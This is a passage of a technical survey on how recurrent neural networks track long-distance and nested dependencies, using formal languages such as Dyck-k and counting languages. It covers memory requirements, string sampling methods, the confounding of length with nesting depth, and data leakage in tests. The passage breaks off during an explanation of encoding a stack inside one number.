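# Long-Distance and Nested Dependencies in Recurrent Networks, and How Formal Languages Test Them

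## Nested and long-distance dependencies in recurrent networks

In the English sentence "The dog that the boys feed sees the girl", the verb *sees* is singular because its subject, *dog*, is singular. Four words separate them, including a second subject and verb, *boys* and *feed*, which are both plural. A dependency is a link in which one item in a sequence constrains a later one. The dependency between *dog* and *sees* is long-distance because other words separate them. The dependency between *boys* and *feed* is nested because it begins and ends inside another.

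Brackets can show the same pattern without words. If a round pair stands for a singular subject and its verb, and a square pair for a plural subject and its verb, the sentence becomes `( [ ] )`. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, just as each verb here must agree with the most recent subject that still lacks a verb.

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores information about earlier symbols in a hidden state, a vector or matrix whose size does not grow with the input. Since about 1990, researchers have asked how well a state of fixed size can keep track of dependencies that span many symbols, or of several unresolved dependencies at once. Much of the evidence comes from formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. In a language of matched brackets, for example, each string either follows the rules or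 breaks them, and the experimenter can control its length and nesting.

Length and nesting are separate difficulties. The distance of a dependency is the number of symbols between its two ends, and nesting depth is the number of dependencies open at once. The strings `[ ( ) ( ) ( ) ]` and `( ( [ [ ] ] ) )` both have eight symbols, with six between the outer brackets. But the first never has more than two brackets open, while the second has four open at its middle. To close the first string correctly, a network must remember that the outer bracket was square while it processes the short pairs inside. To close the second, it must remember the types of four brackets in the right order. Bernardy (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, built a test for each difficulty. One encloses two familiar strings in a new pair of brackets, which increases the distance but keeps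 the depth within the training range. The other adds five opening brackets before a familiar string and their partners after it, which makes the nesting deeper than any in training but also lengthens the distances.

### How a recurrent network updates its state

Every recurrent network applies one rule at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the symbol at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state after the network has read that symbol. The function $f$ and its learned weights are the same at every step. The network's output at step $t$, such as a probability for each possible next symbol, depends on the earlier symbols only through the hidden state.

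The simplest version goes back to Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, whose network copied its hidden values into a set of "context units" and read them back together with the next input. In present notation,

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b),$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of weights, and the function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. (Elman's own function used the range from 0 to 1.) Each step overwrites the entire state. A fact about the first symbol survives to the hundredth only if it comes through the same multiplication and the same squeezing 99 times, and training has trouble finding weights that achieve this, because the error signal usually fades on its way back through so many steps.

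Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network a protected memory. Their LSTM carries a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and controls access to it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, so that 0 blocks an entry and 1 lets it through. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, write the now standard form as follows, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

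$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell is passed to the hidden state $h_t$. Suppose one entry of the cell records that the outer bracket is square. The input gate for that entry opens when the bracket arrives. For the next six symbols, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so $c_t = c_{t-1}$ in that entry and the record does not change. The same gate values would preserve it over six hundred symbols.

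The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced, does without the separate cell. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give its equations as

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) \\
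\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})) \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}$$

The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state is used to compute the candidate. (Some papers swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.) Because a single gate controls both how much old content is kept and how much new content is added, a GRU cannot add new content without giving up old content in the same proportion. Its state is always a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range, whereas an LSTM's cell can grow by up to 1 with every symbol.

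Chung and colleagues compared the three kinds of unit in networks of about equal size. On recorded speech in sequences of 8,000 samples, the average negative log-probability on test data (lower is better) was 7.62 for the simple network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. On the music data, the three had similar scores. The gates evidently helped with speech, but nobody knows which earlier samples a prediction about speech requires, so these scores cannot establish that a network held a particular fact over a particular distance. Bracket strings make it possible to test this because the position of every bracket's partner is known.

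Networks often stack several recurrent layers. The first layer reads the symbols, and each further layer reads the states of the one below. Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2013), in *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update of layer $l$, leaving out constants, as

$$h_t^{(l)} = \phi\left(W_l h_{t-1}^{(l)} + U_l h_t^{(l-1)}\right),$$

with $\phi$ for a function such as tanh. Information moves forward along the sequence and upward through the layers, never down, so a lower layer cannot use what a higher one has worked out. Pascanu and colleagues also point out that "depth" is an ambiguous word here: even a network with one layer is deep in the sense that an early input passes through many nonlinear steps before it affects a late output. "Number of layers" avoids the ambiguity, and keeps the matter apart from nesting depth.

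All the updates so far are nonlinear, because the previous state passes through tanh or $\sigma$. A linear recurrence drops that step. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, define it as

$$S_t = A(x_t)\, S_{t-1} + b(x_t),$$

where the state $S_t$ is a matrix, and $A$ and $b$ may depend on the current input in complicated ways but not on the previous state. The attraction is speed. Two successive updates combine into

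$$S_2 = A_2 A_1 S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which has the same form as a single update. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, before it knows any of the states, and a sequence of a million symbols needs about 20 rounds of combination instead of a million steps in a row. With tanh in between, the two updates do not collapse into one. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, used this method to speed up several networks by as much as nine times, and trained one on an artificial task with a dependency across a million steps.

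Linear recurrence has since reached large language models. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a model with seven billion parameters in which three layers out of four are linear recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet; the rest use attention, the mechanism of the transformer, which looks back at earlier symbols directly. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 also use Gated DeltaNet. The basic DeltaNet update is

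$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the network computes the number $\beta_t$, the key $k_t$ (a vector of length 1) and the value $v_t$ from the current input. With $\beta_t = 1$, the update erases whatever the state held under the key $k_t$ and writes $v_t$ in its place. The gated version also multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, so that old content can fade.

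Linear and nonlinear recurrent networks now differ less in training speed than they once did. *ParaRNN* (2025) trained nonlinear networks in parallel at the scale of language models. According to *ParaTTT* (2026), the method treats the whole series of states as one unknown and solves for it by repeatedly correcting an estimate. Each round of correction is a linear recurrence.

### Brackets, counters and stacks

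A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet of symbols. One way to rank formal languages is by the kind of memory a machine needs to tell which strings belong to them.

A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s. The languages that finite automata recognise are called regular languages. *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* described an early experiment on regular languages and reported that Elman's network, trained on strings from a finite-state grammar, can become a perfect recogniser of it.

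A counter holds one number, which the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. A stack holds a list of items, and the machine can read and remove only the last one added. A finite automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages.

Dyck-k, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the language of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket. For k = 2 its grammar has three rules:

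- X → ( X ) X
- X → [ X ] X
- X → ε

The symbol ε stands for the empty string, and each further type of bracket adds one more rule like the first two. The derivation of `( [ ] )` rewrites X as `( X ) X`, rewrites the inner X to get `( [ X ] X ) X`, and erases the three remaining Xs. The nesting depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Hewitt and colleagues introduced Dyck-(k,m), which keeps only the strings whose depth never exceeds m, because clauses in real text rarely nest more than three deep. This limit makes the language regular, because only finitely many stacks can occur and a finite automaton can have a state for each.

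A single counter can recognize Dyck-1. It adds 1 for every opening bracket, subtracts 1 for every closing bracket, and accepts the string if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. With two types of bracket, counting fails even with a separate counter for each type. In `( [ ) ]`, both counts stay at or above zero and end at zero, but the brackets are not properly nested. All eleven of Bernardy's network configurations exceeded 99% accuracy with one type of bracket, but he declined to conclude that they had learned nesting, since counting would have been enough. Dyck languages with at least two types also matter because, by a theorem of Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck-k by keeping only the strings that a certain finite automaton accepts and then renaming or deleting symbols.

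A stack handles any number of types. Put each opening bracket on it, and at each closing bracket check that the top item is the partner and remove it. For the string `( [ ( ) ] ( ) )` the steps are these, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Step | Symbol | Stack afterwards | Nesting depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
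| 3 | `(` | `( [ (` | 3 | `)` |
| 4 | `)` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| 5 | `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 6 | `(` | `( (` | 2 | `)` |
| 7 | `)` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | empty | 0 | none |

The depth is two after both step 4 and step 6, but a different bracket must close next in each case, so a machine that tracks only the depth cannot determine which one. After steps 1, 5 and 7, the stack is the same, so the same continuations are legal. A network that solves the task can therefore discard all closed pairs.

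### Elman's experiments and three separate questions

In his 1990 paper, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 sentences without nesting, each two or three words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 29 words. The network's hidden states formed groups corresponding to nouns and verbs, with finer groups inside them, such as animals and foods. Elman also noted that units with continuous values could in theory store any amount of information, but that the computer's limited precision and the repeated squeezing of the state restrict how much they store in practice.

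A year later, Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network on sentences with nested clauses. The grammar used a lexicon of 23 items and generated sentences such as "Dog who boys feed sees girl" and "Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". The second is easier than it looks because all three subjects are plural. It corresponds to `[ [ [ ] ] ]`, and a network that always chose a plural verb would get the agreement right. After the words "boys who Mary chases", the trained network predicted a verb that agreed with *boys* and not with *Mary*. Elman also compared the network's hidden states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", which differ in the number of the main subject. The states stayed apart along one direction until the main verb arrived and then converged, so the network was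 keeping the subject's number through the clause and dropping it once it was no longer needed.

This experiment already involved three questions that are often confused in later tests: whether any weights would let the network solve the task, whether training finds them, and whether the solution holds for strings longer or more deeply nested than any in training.

In pilot runs, Elman's network failed to learn when it saw the full range of complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%. The early failures were therefore not evidence that the network lacked the capacity. Conversely, a network that can represent a language may not learn it. Hewitt and colleagues, who constructed weights by hand for Dyck-(k,m), stress that such a result concerns what a network can express, not what it learns in practice.

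The 1991 results offer little on the third question. Elman drew the test sentences from the same generator as the last training set, so the good average score measures performance inside the training range, and he wrote that the network's memory capacity had not been probed. He observed that the representation of nesting degraded after about three levels, and that this hurt most in sentences like the one about the boys, the girls and the dogs, where agreement depends on the level. We cannot tell from this observation alone whether the network was too small for a fourth level, whether training had failed to find weights that could handle one, or whether the training sentences had contained too few examples with four levels.

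## Choosing a test language and sampling its strings

The choice of language and the method of sampling its strings determine much of what a test can reveal. The language determines what a correct solution has to remember, and the sampling method determines how often the network has to remember that much.

### How much memory each language needs

A machine that reads a string from left to right can be in the same state after two different beginnings only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. It therefore needs one state for each group of beginnings that share the same legal continuations. The memory it needs, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

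The language $a^n b^n$ contains every string of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The continuation *bbb* completes a run of three *a*'s but not a run of four, so every count needs its own state, and counts up to $n$ take about $\log_2 n$ bits. Dyck-1 is similar because only the nesting depth affects what may follow, and in a string with $n$ pairs of brackets the depth is between 0 and $n$.

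One counter is not enough for $a^n b^n c^n$, because checking the *b*'s erases the count of *a*'s. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, describes a machine with two counters. The first goes up for each *a* and down for each *b*, and the second goes up for each *b* and down for each *c*. Two counts take about twice as many bits as one, which is still very few.

With a second type of bracket, a recogniser must track the order of the open brackets as well as their number. After `( [` the string must close with `] )`, and after `[ (` with `) ]`. Each order of opening brackets has its own closing sequence, so $n$ opening brackets of $k$ types can leave $k^n$ different stacks, and telling them apart takes $n \log_2 k$ bits. After 20 opening brackets of two types, the depth fits into five bits, but the stack could be any of 1,048,576. With $c$ counters, the number of possible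 combinations of values grows roughly as $n^c$, while the number of stacks of two bracket types doubles with each further opening bracket, so any fixed number of counters is eventually too few. Merrill gives this as the reason no counter machine recognises Dyck-2.

In Dyck-(k,m) at most $m$ brackets are open at once, so the number of stacks is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^m = \frac{k^{m+1}-1}{k-1}.$$

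For $k=2$ and $m=3$, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, which four bits can encode regardless of the string's length. The number of stacks is finite but can be very large. There are over 34 billion in the hardest version on which Hewitt and colleagues trained networks, which has 128 bracket types and a depth limit of five. A list of five brackets at seven bits each can represent nearly all of them, whereas a table with a separate entry for each stack would be impractically large.

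In copying and reversal, a machine reads a word, then a marker, and then the same word again, forwards for copying and backwards for reversal. For a word of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of $k$, the machine must store $n \log_2 k$ bits in both tasks, but it retrieves the symbols in different orders. Reversal resembles a Dyck string in which every bracket opens before any closes, and a stack returns the symbols in the right order. Copying requires retrieving the first symbol first, which a single stack cannot do, and the language of copied words is not context-free. In copying, exactly $n$ symbols, counting the marker, separate each symbol from its copy, while in reversal the number ranges from 1 to $2n-1$.

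Some languages have long-distance dependencies but no nesting. One is parity, the set of strings with an even number of 1s. Recognizing it takes one bit of memory, yet the first symbol affects the answer as much as the last. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps, a common test of linear recurrences, takes seven bits because there are 120 possible orders. An early swap can change where every object ends up. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, contrast parity with majority, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s. Majority requires a running count, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits for a string of length $n$.

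The table gives the bits for $n$ = 1,000, where $n$ is the number of repetitions, of bracket pairs or of symbols in the word:

| Language | What the state must hold | Bits | Requires nesting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | one count, and whether the *b*'s have begun | 11 | no |
| Dyck-1 | one count | 10 | no |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | two counts | 19 | no |
| Dyck-2 | all open brackets, in order | about 1,000 | yes |
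| Dyck-(2,3) | up to three open brackets, in order | 4 | yes, to depth 3 |
| Reversal, two symbols | the whole word | about 1,000 | yes |
| Copying, two symbols | the whole word | about 1,000 | no |
| Parity | odd or even | 1 | no |
| Order of five objects | one of 120 orders | 7 | no |

### Why counting is no evidence of nesting

A network can recognize the language of strings like *aaabbb* with either a stack or a single counter. A stack pairs the last *a* with the first *b* and works outwards, as in `( ( ( ) ) )`. Because all the *a*'s are identical, pairing the first *a* with the first *b*, or only comparing totals, gives the same answer on every string, whether or not it is in the language. A network that cannot store the order of two different brackets can therefore still score perfectly at any length.

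*Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) raised this point about an earlier experiment, in which a network with an external memory had learned Dyck-1 in a stack-like way. The paper also reported that nobody had yet shown a recurrent network without added memory learning a Dyck language with more than one type of bracket.

Success on a language that ranks higher in the usual hierarchy of formal languages is not necessarily a stronger result. $a^n b^n c^n$ is not context-free, which puts it a class above Dyck-2, but the table lists 19 bits for it and about 1,000 for Dyck-2. As Merrill explains, neither counters nor a stack can do everything the other can. Two counters can recognise $a^n b^n c^n$, which a stack cannot, and a stack can recognise Dyck-2, which no fixed number of counters can. A test of nesting therefore needs at least two types of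 bracket.

### What the Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem does and does not imply

Papers often justify Dyck-2 as a test by the theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger. In symbols, the theorem is that every context-free language $L$ has the form

$$L = h(D_k \cap R).$$

Here $D_k$ is Dyck-k for some $k$, $R$ is a regular language, and $h$ is a homomorphism, which replaces each bracket with a fixed, possibly empty string.

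A network that learns Dyck-2 may not be able to learn every context-free language. Merrill mentions, as an example of this gap, the language consisting of all strings $a^n b^n$ and all strings $a^n b^{2n}$. To build it from Dyck-2, let $R$ contain the strings that use only one type of bracket and put all the opening brackets first. Then let $h$ turn `(` and `[` into *a*, `)` into *b*, and `]` into *bb*. The string `( ( ) )` becomes *aabb*, and `[ [ ] ]` becomes *aabbbb*.

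A reader that sees only the letters cannot tell round brackets from square ones, because the homomorphism has erased the difference. After *aabb*, the string may therefore be complete or halfway to *aabbbb*. A stack machine that removed one item for each *b* now has an empty stack and cannot check whether exactly two more *b*'s follow. One that removed an item for every second *b* still has an item left and no basis for accepting *aabb*. A pushdown automaton can recognise the language if it may guess at the start which case it is in and accepts whenever some guess succeeds, but no deterministic pushdown automaton can. A recurrent network has one hidden state after each prefix and cannot guess, so it would have to keep both possibilities open, which training on Dyck-2 does not teach it to do.

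The number of bracket types is a smaller obstacle. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, note that every Dyck language with more than two types reduces to Dyck-2. Four types can be written as the pairs `((`, `([`, `[(` and `[[`, each closed by its mirror image. But this doubles the nesting depth, so a network that is reliable to depth ten in Dyck-2 would be reliable only to depth five with four types. The network would also have to track the automaton for $R$ as well as the stack. And the theorem concerns which strings a language contains, so it doesn't show whether training will find a solution for $L$.

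Failure is easier to interpret. Dyck-2 is itself context-free, so a kind of network that cannot learn it cannot learn all context-free languages.

### Longer random strings are also deeper

With the language fixed, the experimenter still has to choose among its strings. The obvious method is to draw uniformly, so that every string with $n$ pairs is equally likely. It has an awkward property. De Bruijn, Knuth and Rice showed in 1972 that, as Heuberger, Prodinger and Wagner (2015), in *The height of multiple edge plane trees*, recall, the average height of a random plane tree grows as

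$$\sqrt{\pi n}.$$

A plane tree is a branching diagram in which the order of the branches matters, and a bracket string encodes one with a pair of brackets for each edge. The greatest nesting depth of a random string with $n$ pairs therefore has the same distribution as the height of a random tree with $n$ edges, as *Discrete excursions* explains. Prodinger (2026), in *The height of Dyck paths and checkerboard labellings*, uses the same result but counts only every other level, and so gets half the value.

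The formula gives an average maximum depth of about 9 for 25 pairs, 18 for 100 and 35 for 400, so quadrupling the length doubles the depth. It includes only the leading term and gives somewhat high values for short strings. For example, four pairs can form 14 patterns, whose average maximum depth is 34/14, or about 2.4, but the formula gives 3.5. According to *On individual leaf depths of trees* (2023), the depths at all positions of a random string add up to about $\sqrt{\pi n^3}$. Dividing by the $2n$ positions gives an average depth of half the average maximum, so the typical depth grows in proportion to the maximum.

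A test on longer strings drawn uniformly is also a test on more deeply nested ones. Sampling from a grammar with fixed probabilities is unlikely to avoid this, because many families of random trees follow the same limiting law, with a different constant.

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured how nesting depth affects LSTMs' accuracy on strings longer than those in training. They trained the networks on 10,000 Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and counted a test string as correct only if the network identified the legal next symbols at every step. With no limit on depth, the networks got 99.5% of new strings right at the training lengths, but 75.1% at 52 to 100 symbols. When they capped depth at ten in both training and test strings, accuracy was 99.6% at 52 to 100 symbols and 96.0% at 102 to 150. Most of the failure on longer strings in the first test was therefore due to their greater depth.

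With four types of bracket, the depth cap also raised accuracy on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, from 50.7% to 95.1%. But accuracy still fell to 87.0% on the longest strings. Since the cap was the same at every length, depth beyond the training range cannot explain that drop.

### Ways to separate length from depth

A depth bound is the most common remedy, but it works only if the training strings already reach the bound. Otherwise longer strings will still contain depths that are new to the network. Hewitt and colleagues generated their strings symbol by symbol. The sampler opened a bracket or ended the string with equal probability when nothing was open, had to close a bracket at the maximum depth, and opened or closed one with equal probability in between. The depth therefore follows a random walk, which takes $m^2$ steps on average to climb from zero to the maximum $m$ and another $m^2$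 to return. Three round trips take $6m^2$ steps on average, which is 54 for $m=3$ and 150 for $m=5$, and the longest training strings had room for them, at 84 and 180 symbols respectively. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) also set a minimum training length for the same reason, using strings of 130 to 165 symbols for $m=5$. Both choices of length were meant to keep the network from succeeding by simple tricks, such as remembering the first few brackets in order to close the last few.

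Bounding the nesting depth turns a context-free language into a regular one, so success is no longer evidence about unlimited nesting. A bound also does not always make a test easier. Altabaa and colleagues draw bracket strings uniformly, with a depth bound of four, eight or none. They classified unbounded Dyck-1 as a task on which small transformers generalise to longer inputs, but not bounded Dyck-1.

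A grammar's probabilities influence the structure of the sampled strings without fixing it. Bhattamishra and colleagues used a grammar that wraps a string in a new pair of brackets with probability $p$, splits it into two side by side with probability $q$, and otherwise stops. Raising $p$ favours nesting, and raising $q$ favours sequences of separate groups. They trained an LSTM on Dyck-2 with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.25$, and its accuracy stayed between 99.1% and 99.6% on test strings drawn with other values. All these strings were within the training range of lengths, though.

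Length is harder to control this way. At each step, an unfinished part of the string produces an average of $p + 2q$ new ones. For the values used in training, this average is exactly 1, the borderline between strings that soon stop and strings that may grow forever, so lengths vary enormously. *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) deals with this by first drawing a length uniformly from a range, then sampling a string of that length according to the grammar. For regular languages, which include Dyck-(k,m), *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm for sampling strings of a given length.

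The grammar in *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* has separate settings for the average number of splits, set to 1, and the average nesting depth, set to 40. When the string length is fixed, these settings influence the strings' structure but don't guarantee those averages, since a string of 40 symbols can nest at most 20 deep.

A small change in the probability of opening a bracket can make nesting much deeper. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses an opening probability of 0.6 in a bracket task for reasoning models, to favour deep nesting slightly. At that probability, depth increases by 0.2 levels per symbol on average. If the sampler continues until the remaining symbols are just enough to close every open bracket, depth peaks at about a sixth of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 symbols, that is about 167 levels,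 compared with about 40 in a uniform draw. The peak also grows in proportion to the string's length instead of its square root.

Templates give exact control over each string. To test distance alone, one can lengthen `[ ( ) ( ) ( ) ]` to fifty round pairs, so that the outer dependency spans 100 symbols at the same depth. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) does something similar with 30 types of bracket and a depth limit of five. It trains on 10,000 random strings of at most 40 symbols, then tests on random strings of up to 2,560 symbols and, separately, on a template that begins with random opening brackets and then opens and closes brackets in a regular rhythm. If a network does well on the random strings and badly on the template, length alone does not explain the failure. However, templates look like nothing in the training data,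 so a network may fail on one because of its unfamiliar rhythm rather than the distance being tested.

Researchers can also draw one large set and sort it afterwards by length or depth. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this with 20 types of bracket and a depth limit of ten. For the length test, the training strings had at most 64 symbols and the test strings at least 128. For the depth test, the training strings nested at most four deep and the test strings at least eight. This method is easy, but it discards most of the data. Out of 10,000 training strings, only 759 were short enough for the length test and 567 shallow enough for the depth test. It also leaves length and depth linked, since the shallow strings in a random set tend to be the short ones.

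No method can separate length and depth completely. A bracket with $d-1$ further brackets open inside it must enclose at least $2(d-1)$ symbols, so the minimum distance between a bracket and its match grows with depth. The best available control is to keep total length the same while increasing depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this in a further set of experiments, using strings of 2 to 100 symbols throughout, with depths of up to 15 in training and greater depths in the tests.

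### How the distribution of training lengths changes the result

The mix of lengths inside the training range matters too, even for languages that need only counting. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, trained LSTMs with a single layer on three counting languages: $a^n b^n$ (with two hidden units), $a^n b^n c^n$ (with three) and its extension to a fourth letter, *d* (with four). In every round of training the network saw 1,000 strings with $n$ between 1 and 50. Only the distribution of $n$ differed:

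- uniform, with every value equally likely;
- U-shaped, with many short and many long strings and few in between;
- right-tailed, with mostly short strings and an average $n$ of about 9;
- left-tailed, with mostly long strings and an average $n$ of about 42.

After each round, they froze the weights and tested the network on the language's strings in order of length until it had made five mistakes. They recorded the string length at the first and fifth mistakes and averaged each over ten runs with different initial weights.

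The uniform distribution gave the best generalisation in all three languages. In the two longer languages, the U-shaped distribution came next, ahead of both lopsided ones. Networks trained on the left-tailed distribution made mistakes in these two languages at lengths inside the training range, but got many longer strings right. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of short strings, and a calculation from their distribution supports this explanation. Among 1,000 left-tailed strings, fewer than one on average has an $n$ of 10 or less. The right-tailed distribution is its mirror image, with fewer than one string in 1,000 above $n = 40$, but the networks trained on it were correct up to 50. In these experiments, networks extended a count upwards from short strings more easily than downwards from long ones.

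Networks trained only on $n$ from 50 to 100 sometimes generalized to shorter strings. They handled many shorter strings of $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$, but for $a^n b^n c^n$ they always failed on the shortest one. A researcher who tested the $a^n b^n c^n$ networks from the shortest string up and recorded only the first mistake would have concluded that they had learned nothing.

Two further results show the risk of reading too much into a single run. Ten networks trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ under identical conditions, apart from their initial weights, reached about the same training error, but each made its first mistake at a different length. And on a string with 1,000 of each letter, a network with 36 hidden units, far more than $a^n b^n$ requires, predicted the end of the string after 997 *b*'s. A score for whole strings would count that as a failure, the same as for a network that had never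 learned to count.

These results come from small LSTMs in 2018, and the ranking of the four distributions may not hold for other networks or for bracket languages. Researchers still need to report the distribution they use, because changing it alone altered how far the same network generalised.

### Familiar pieces in unfamiliar strings

Removing training strings from a test set is a sensible precaution, but it makes the test hardly any stricter, because whole strings rarely repeat and those that remain can still contain little that is new. Dyck-2 has about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ strings with 25 pairs of brackets, so a uniform draw at that length will almost never produce a repeat. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) removed every training string from one of its test sets. The results were nearly identical to those on a set of strings longer than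 32 symbols whose patterns of opening and closing, ignoring bracket type, never occurred in training.

Short pieces, by contrast, repeat often. Bhattamishra and colleagues count 1,619 Dyck-2 strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty one. Only 50 of the non-empty strings have six symbols or fewer, and a training set of 10,000 strings will contain all of those many times. Every longer string is built from such pieces, placed side by side or inside one another. The researchers had a trained LSTM generate every string of up to ten symbols that it classified as legal, and it produced exactly the correct 1,619. This check is exhaustive, but it covers strings that could largely have appeared in the training data, whole or as parts of longer ones.

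A network that remembers only the last five symbols can still close a bracket correctly whenever its partner is among those five. If the sampler opens and closes brackets with equal probability, half of all brackets close immediately, an eighth close after two intervening symbols, and a sixteenth close after four, for a total of 69%. A depth bound raises this share because it forces brackets to close sooner. A network with no long-distance memory could therefore use familiar pieces to close more than two thirds of the brackets in such a test, even on strings it had never seen.

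The same problem arises with stacks. If every stack that occurs in the test has also occurred in training, a network might pass by treating each one as a separate item, without any notion of a list. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this. The figures below are for their largest training sets, of 20 million symbols, and a depth limit of five:

| Types of bracket | Share of all possible stacks seen in training | Share of the stacks in the test seen in training |
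|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 15% | 58% |
| 128 | 0.03% | 31% |

The LSTMs closed brackets almost without error in all four cases. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that the networks perform operations like those of a stack. Memorised stacks could explain the results with two or eight types, but not with 128, where more than two thirds of the stacks in the test were new. Using many types of bracket is therefore an easy way to guard against leakage. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* uses 30 types, which allow 24.3 million different stacks of depth five. Its training strings contain at most 400,000 symbols in total, so training can have covered no more than 2% of those stacks.

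A stricter method is to hold out a combination of symbols instead of individual strings. For example, one could delete every training string in which a round bracket opens directly inside a square one, and then test on strings that contain this combination. Both brackets would still appear in training, but never in that combination. However, a network might reasonably infer from such data that the combination is illegal, in which case its failure would be consistent with the training data.

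For counting languages, extra types do not help, and only greater length brings new situations. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (2020) tested four networks on judging whether the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s in a string differ by less than five, after training them on strings of up to 64 symbols. One was a quasi-recurrent network, whose gates depend on the input but not on the previous hidden state. An idealised version of this network provably cannot recognise the language. It still scored 100% on new strings of 64 symbols, like the other three, because random strings of that length seldom produce a difference that training has not already covered. On longer strings, its accuracy dropped sooner than that of the others.

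## What one recurrent layer can represent

When a network fails on one of these languages, it matters whether any weights would have let it succeed. For networks with one recurrent layer, the published answers seem to conflict. Some papers prove that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, others that they recognise only regular languages. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to the proofs' different assumptions about how many digits each number in the hidden state may have and how the machine rounds it.

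### A stack inside one number

If the number of digits has no limit, a single number can hold an entire stack. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, write the stack as a fraction in base 4. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top item comes directly after the point. The number 0 represents the empty stack. To push the bit $b$, the network shifts all digits one place to the right and puts the new one in front:

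$$s \to \frac{s}{4} + \frac{2b+1}{4}$$

To pop it, the network reverses the step:

$$s \to 4s - (2b+1)$$

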